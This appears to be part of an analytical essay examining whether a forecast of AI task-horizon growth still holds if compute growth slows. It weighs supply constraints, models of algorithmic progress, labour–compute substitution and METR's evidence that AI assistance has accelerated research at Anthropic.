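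Supply may limit compute growth before money does. Bao and Zhang report in *OpenAI expects $750 billion of compute spending by 2030* that OpenAI still considered itself very short of compute in September 2026. They also cite Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that supply could meet only about 70% of demand. Such shortages could raise prices, so that each dollar buys fewer operations than the paper's forecast assumes. New data centres also take years to come into use. OpenAI's planned data centre in Georgia, announced in July 2026, will receive its 3.2 gigawatts of power between 2028 and 2032.

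A slowdown around 2028 therefore remains plausible, but its effect depends on which past growth rate the forecast uses. If horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, starting from 27 hours in November 2026, and compute growth fell to a quarter of its past rate at the start of 2028, the doubling time would rise to 14.4 months. One-month tasks at 80% reliability would then arrive in mid-2029 instead of May 2028, a delay of about one year rather than seven. This calculation assumes that the faster growth has a lasting cause that still depends on compute. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributes most of a similar speed-up at Anthropic to AI's own contribution to research.

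## Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute alone

The forecasting rule treats compute as the only driver of algorithmic progress. If AI systems now do much of the research at companies such as Anthropic, algorithms might keep improving quickly after compute growth slows, and the forecast delays would be too long.

### Why the model leaves out research labour

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of the ideas equation because they find it plausible that compute is the bottleneck and because this keeps the link between compute and time horizons simple. They acknowledge that the assumption is open to dispute.

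The assumption also rules out a software-only singularity, which needs a loop in which better algorithms lead to more research. Suppose that AI systems did all the research and that labour was the only input. Better algorithms make each AI researcher cheaper to run, so a fixed stock of chips could run a number of them proportional to A. Putting A in place of E in the ideas equation gives:

growth of A ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

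Each improvement speeds up the next if λ is larger than β, but the feedback loop gradually dies out if λ is smaller. The compute-only version has no such loop, because better algorithms do not give a company more experimental compute.

Whether λ exceeds β is uncertain. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by counting published papers. Their central estimates of λ/β were above 1, but the plausible ranges included values below 1. The value of 0.95 comes from their other method, which uses OpenAI's compute and staff numbers and ignores what the company learns from outside research.

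### Adding human researchers

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, L, to the ideas equation. Research input becomes E^(1−α) × L^α, where α is labour's share, and the steady state becomes:

growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker set α at 0.67 and λ/β at 0.95, and assume OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year (a continuous growth rate of 0.47). They calculate that if compute growth halved while hiring continued at the same pace, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

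The stated parameters give a fall slightly smaller than 45%. Ho and Whitfill put the growth rate of OpenAI's compute at 1.3. Compute then contributes (1 + 0.95 × 0.33) × 1.3 = 1.71 to the growth rate of effective compute, and staff contribute 0.95 × 0.67 × 0.47 = 0.30, for a total of 2.01. Halving compute growth lowers the total to 1.15, a fall of 43%. For the fall to be 45%, compute would need to have grown nearly eightfold a year.

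The appendix also seems to swap the shares of compute and labour. In Ho and Whitfill's article, 0.67 is the share of compute, based on a guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of research spending. Labour's share is then 0.33, and the fall becomes 47%. Their figure for OpenAI's staff growth is higher too, at about 2.3-fold a year, which would make the fall 44%.

These differences hardly matter if compute growth only halves, but they matter more in a deeper slowdown. If compute growth fell to a quarter of its past rate, the compute-only rule would give a doubling time of 28 months. If staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the doubling time would be about 19 months with the appendix's parameters, or 23 with the shares corrected. However, Whitfill and colleagues think it plausible that hiring would slow along with compute, since the same investment pays for both. If staff growth fell in the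 same proportion as compute growth, the compute-only rule would hold exactly.

### How fast algorithms have improved

The model also gives an estimate of past algorithmic progress. Rearranging the equation for horizon growth gives:

growth of A = (growth of Y / γ) − growth of C

Whitfill and colleagues applied this formula to all the non-Chinese models in METR's data for which Epoch AI had estimated training compute, and got a growth rate of 1.265, or 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. The upper end is high partly because the formula divides by γ, so a slightly lower γ gives a much higher estimate of algorithmic progress. The estimate covers improvements made after pretraining, but its γ comes only from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

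Other estimates are similarly uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that nearly all the evidence points to very fast progress, with the compute needed for a given capability falling several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more.

The forecast depends on what causes this progress. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only about a quarter. By a calculation not in the paper, the doubling time would then rise from seven months to between nine and ten, rather than to 14. Across the paper's 95% interval for algorithmic progress, the cut in horizon growth ranges from about a seventh to a third.

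Whitfill had already questioned how researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues inferred it from the performance of published language models, given their size, data and year. Whitfill points out that companies choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most data, researchers would attribute some of the gains from algorithms to data and underestimate algorithmic progress. They would overestimate it if companies with good algorithms used less data because they needed less.

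The error could be large. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when algorithm quality and data had a correlation of 0.5, and at 93% when the correlation was −0.5. In controlled experiments, the exponent for the benefit of more data is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' estimate is about 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap would mean that Ho and colleagues overstated algorithmic progress about ninefold. Whitfill warns that the two figures could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

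The 3.5-fold estimate partly avoids this bias because γ comes from comparing models built with the same algorithms. But it does not show why algorithms improved, and whether the fall is a quarter or a half depends on that.

### Whether AI researchers could replace compute

Human staff grow too slowly to overturn the forecast, but the number of AI systems doing research could grow much faster. These systems might design experiments so well that a company needs fewer or smaller ones, or they might produce ideas faster than the company can test them.

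Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. This is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and AI researchers could keep improving algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute eventually holds research back however many researchers there are.

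Their two specifications produced opposite results. When the research input was raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour and compute were strong substitutes. When the input was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

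The answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to wages. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Spending a larger share on compute as it got cheaper means they were using it in place of labor. But that share also grew as large experiments became more expensive, so companies probably can't do without those experiments.

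The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, as The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the test of the second specification, because it keeps the number of large experiments constant throughout the data.

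Even the second result would not support the forecasting model. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, as the model assumes, the number of near-frontier experiments stays constant. Compute growth would then add nothing to algorithmic research, but the ideas equation makes that research depend entirely on compute growth.

Even if compute and research labor are complements, algorithmic progress can speed up a lot before compute limits it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers with today's compute would make algorithms improve about 30 times faster.

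The formula in the paper's appendix has an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of exactly 1. Ho and Whitfill show that a software-only singularity then requires λ/β times labour's share to exceed 1. With labour's share at about a third, the product is below 1 for all their estimates.

The proportional rule could survive full automation in this case. Suppose that AI systems supply all the research labour, and that their number grows in proportion to both A and compute. The same equations then imply that algorithms would eventually grow at 1.4 times the rate of compute, instead of 0.95 times. Horizons would lengthen over a fifth faster for any given compute growth, but halving compute growth would still halve horizon growth, because AI researchers run on compute. The transition would take time, however, and research labour could grow much faster than compute while it lasted.

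Whitfill has since helped to model such feedback directly. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham summarise *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper they wrote with seven other economists. They consider several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data, shortages of compute for training, experiments or running AI researchers, and AI becoming good at particular tasks but not at research as a whole. They find none of the evidence overwhelming and cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". The most uncertain part of their model is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI becomes more capable, and they describe their numbers as a loose first draft.

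### Evidence of faster research in 2026

The most detailed evidence of such an acceleration is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

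Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers tentatively attribute 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. They think other factors mattered more in late 2025. The speed-up falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

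Experimental compute, which is the input in the ideas equation, could still drive algorithmic progress even if training compute does not. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. If software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, as Tadepalli assumes, counting this extra compute separately reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to below half.

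Compute alone is still an unlikely explanation. In the steady state of the compute-only model, the speed of progress doubles only if the growth rate of R&D compute doubles. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), and doubling that growth rate would mean sixteenfold growth a year. The figure includes the cost of serving users, so R&D compute may have grown faster than the total, but sixteenfold growth would require a very large shift of chips into research.

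The same findings suggest that AI labour is a poor substitute for compute. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that because training compute also contributes to capabilities, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. The required increase grows as ideas get harder to find, and Cotra guesses that it may now be about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold. If these figures are right, ten times as much research labour has only doubled the pace of progress.

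Controlled measurements of how much AI speeds up research are rare. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using one of two Claude models chosen at random. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The speed-up over working without AI would be larger, but the pilot tested only one task with an easily measured result. Research also involves choosing what to work on and waiting for experiments to finish.

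The Anthropic evidence makes it hard to argue that research labour has no effect on algorithmic progress. But Anthropic's compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so the evidence does not show that AI researchers could keep up the pace of progress without rapidly growing compute.

### A cut in compute compared with slower growth

A 2026 calculation based on the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might come to automate AI research, estimates how much a company's AI progress would slow if it lost most of its R&D compute. It assumes that compute and labour stop growing once AI reaches a certain milestone. If the company also loses nine-tenths of its R&D compute, getting from that milestone to a later one takes about six times as long as it would without the loss, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

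Progress at first slows tenfold, because training, experiments and AI researchers all have a tenth of their former compute. But the company keeps its best existing model and can continue training it. As algorithms improve, each unit of new training adds more, so progress regains some of its lost speed. If further improvements in algorithms were extremely hard to find, the slowdown would remain tenfold.

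In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a one-time cut in compute would eventually delay milestones by a fixed amount. Suppose that compute fell tenfold and then resumed its past growth of 3.3-fold a year. It would take about two years to return to its earlier level. Once algorithms had adjusted, horizons would grow as fast as before, and every later milestone would arrive about two years late. If the growth rate of compute halved instead, the delay would keep growing, because every further doubling of the horizon would take twice as long.

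The sixfold figure cannot be put into the forecasting rule because it compares two cases with zero compute growth, and the rule predicts no horizon growth in either. The closest comparison is with the ideas equation, in which a tenfold cut in experimental compute immediately slows algorithmic progress tenfold if λ is 1, and about threefold if λ is 0.5.

The simulation includes human and AI labour, but algorithmic progress in it depends almost entirely on experimental compute once AI does most of the research. This is close to what Whitfill and colleagues assume, but it is not independent evidence for their assumption, because the strength of the simulation's compute bottleneck comes from a poll of AI researchers, not from measurements of what happens when a company has less compute.
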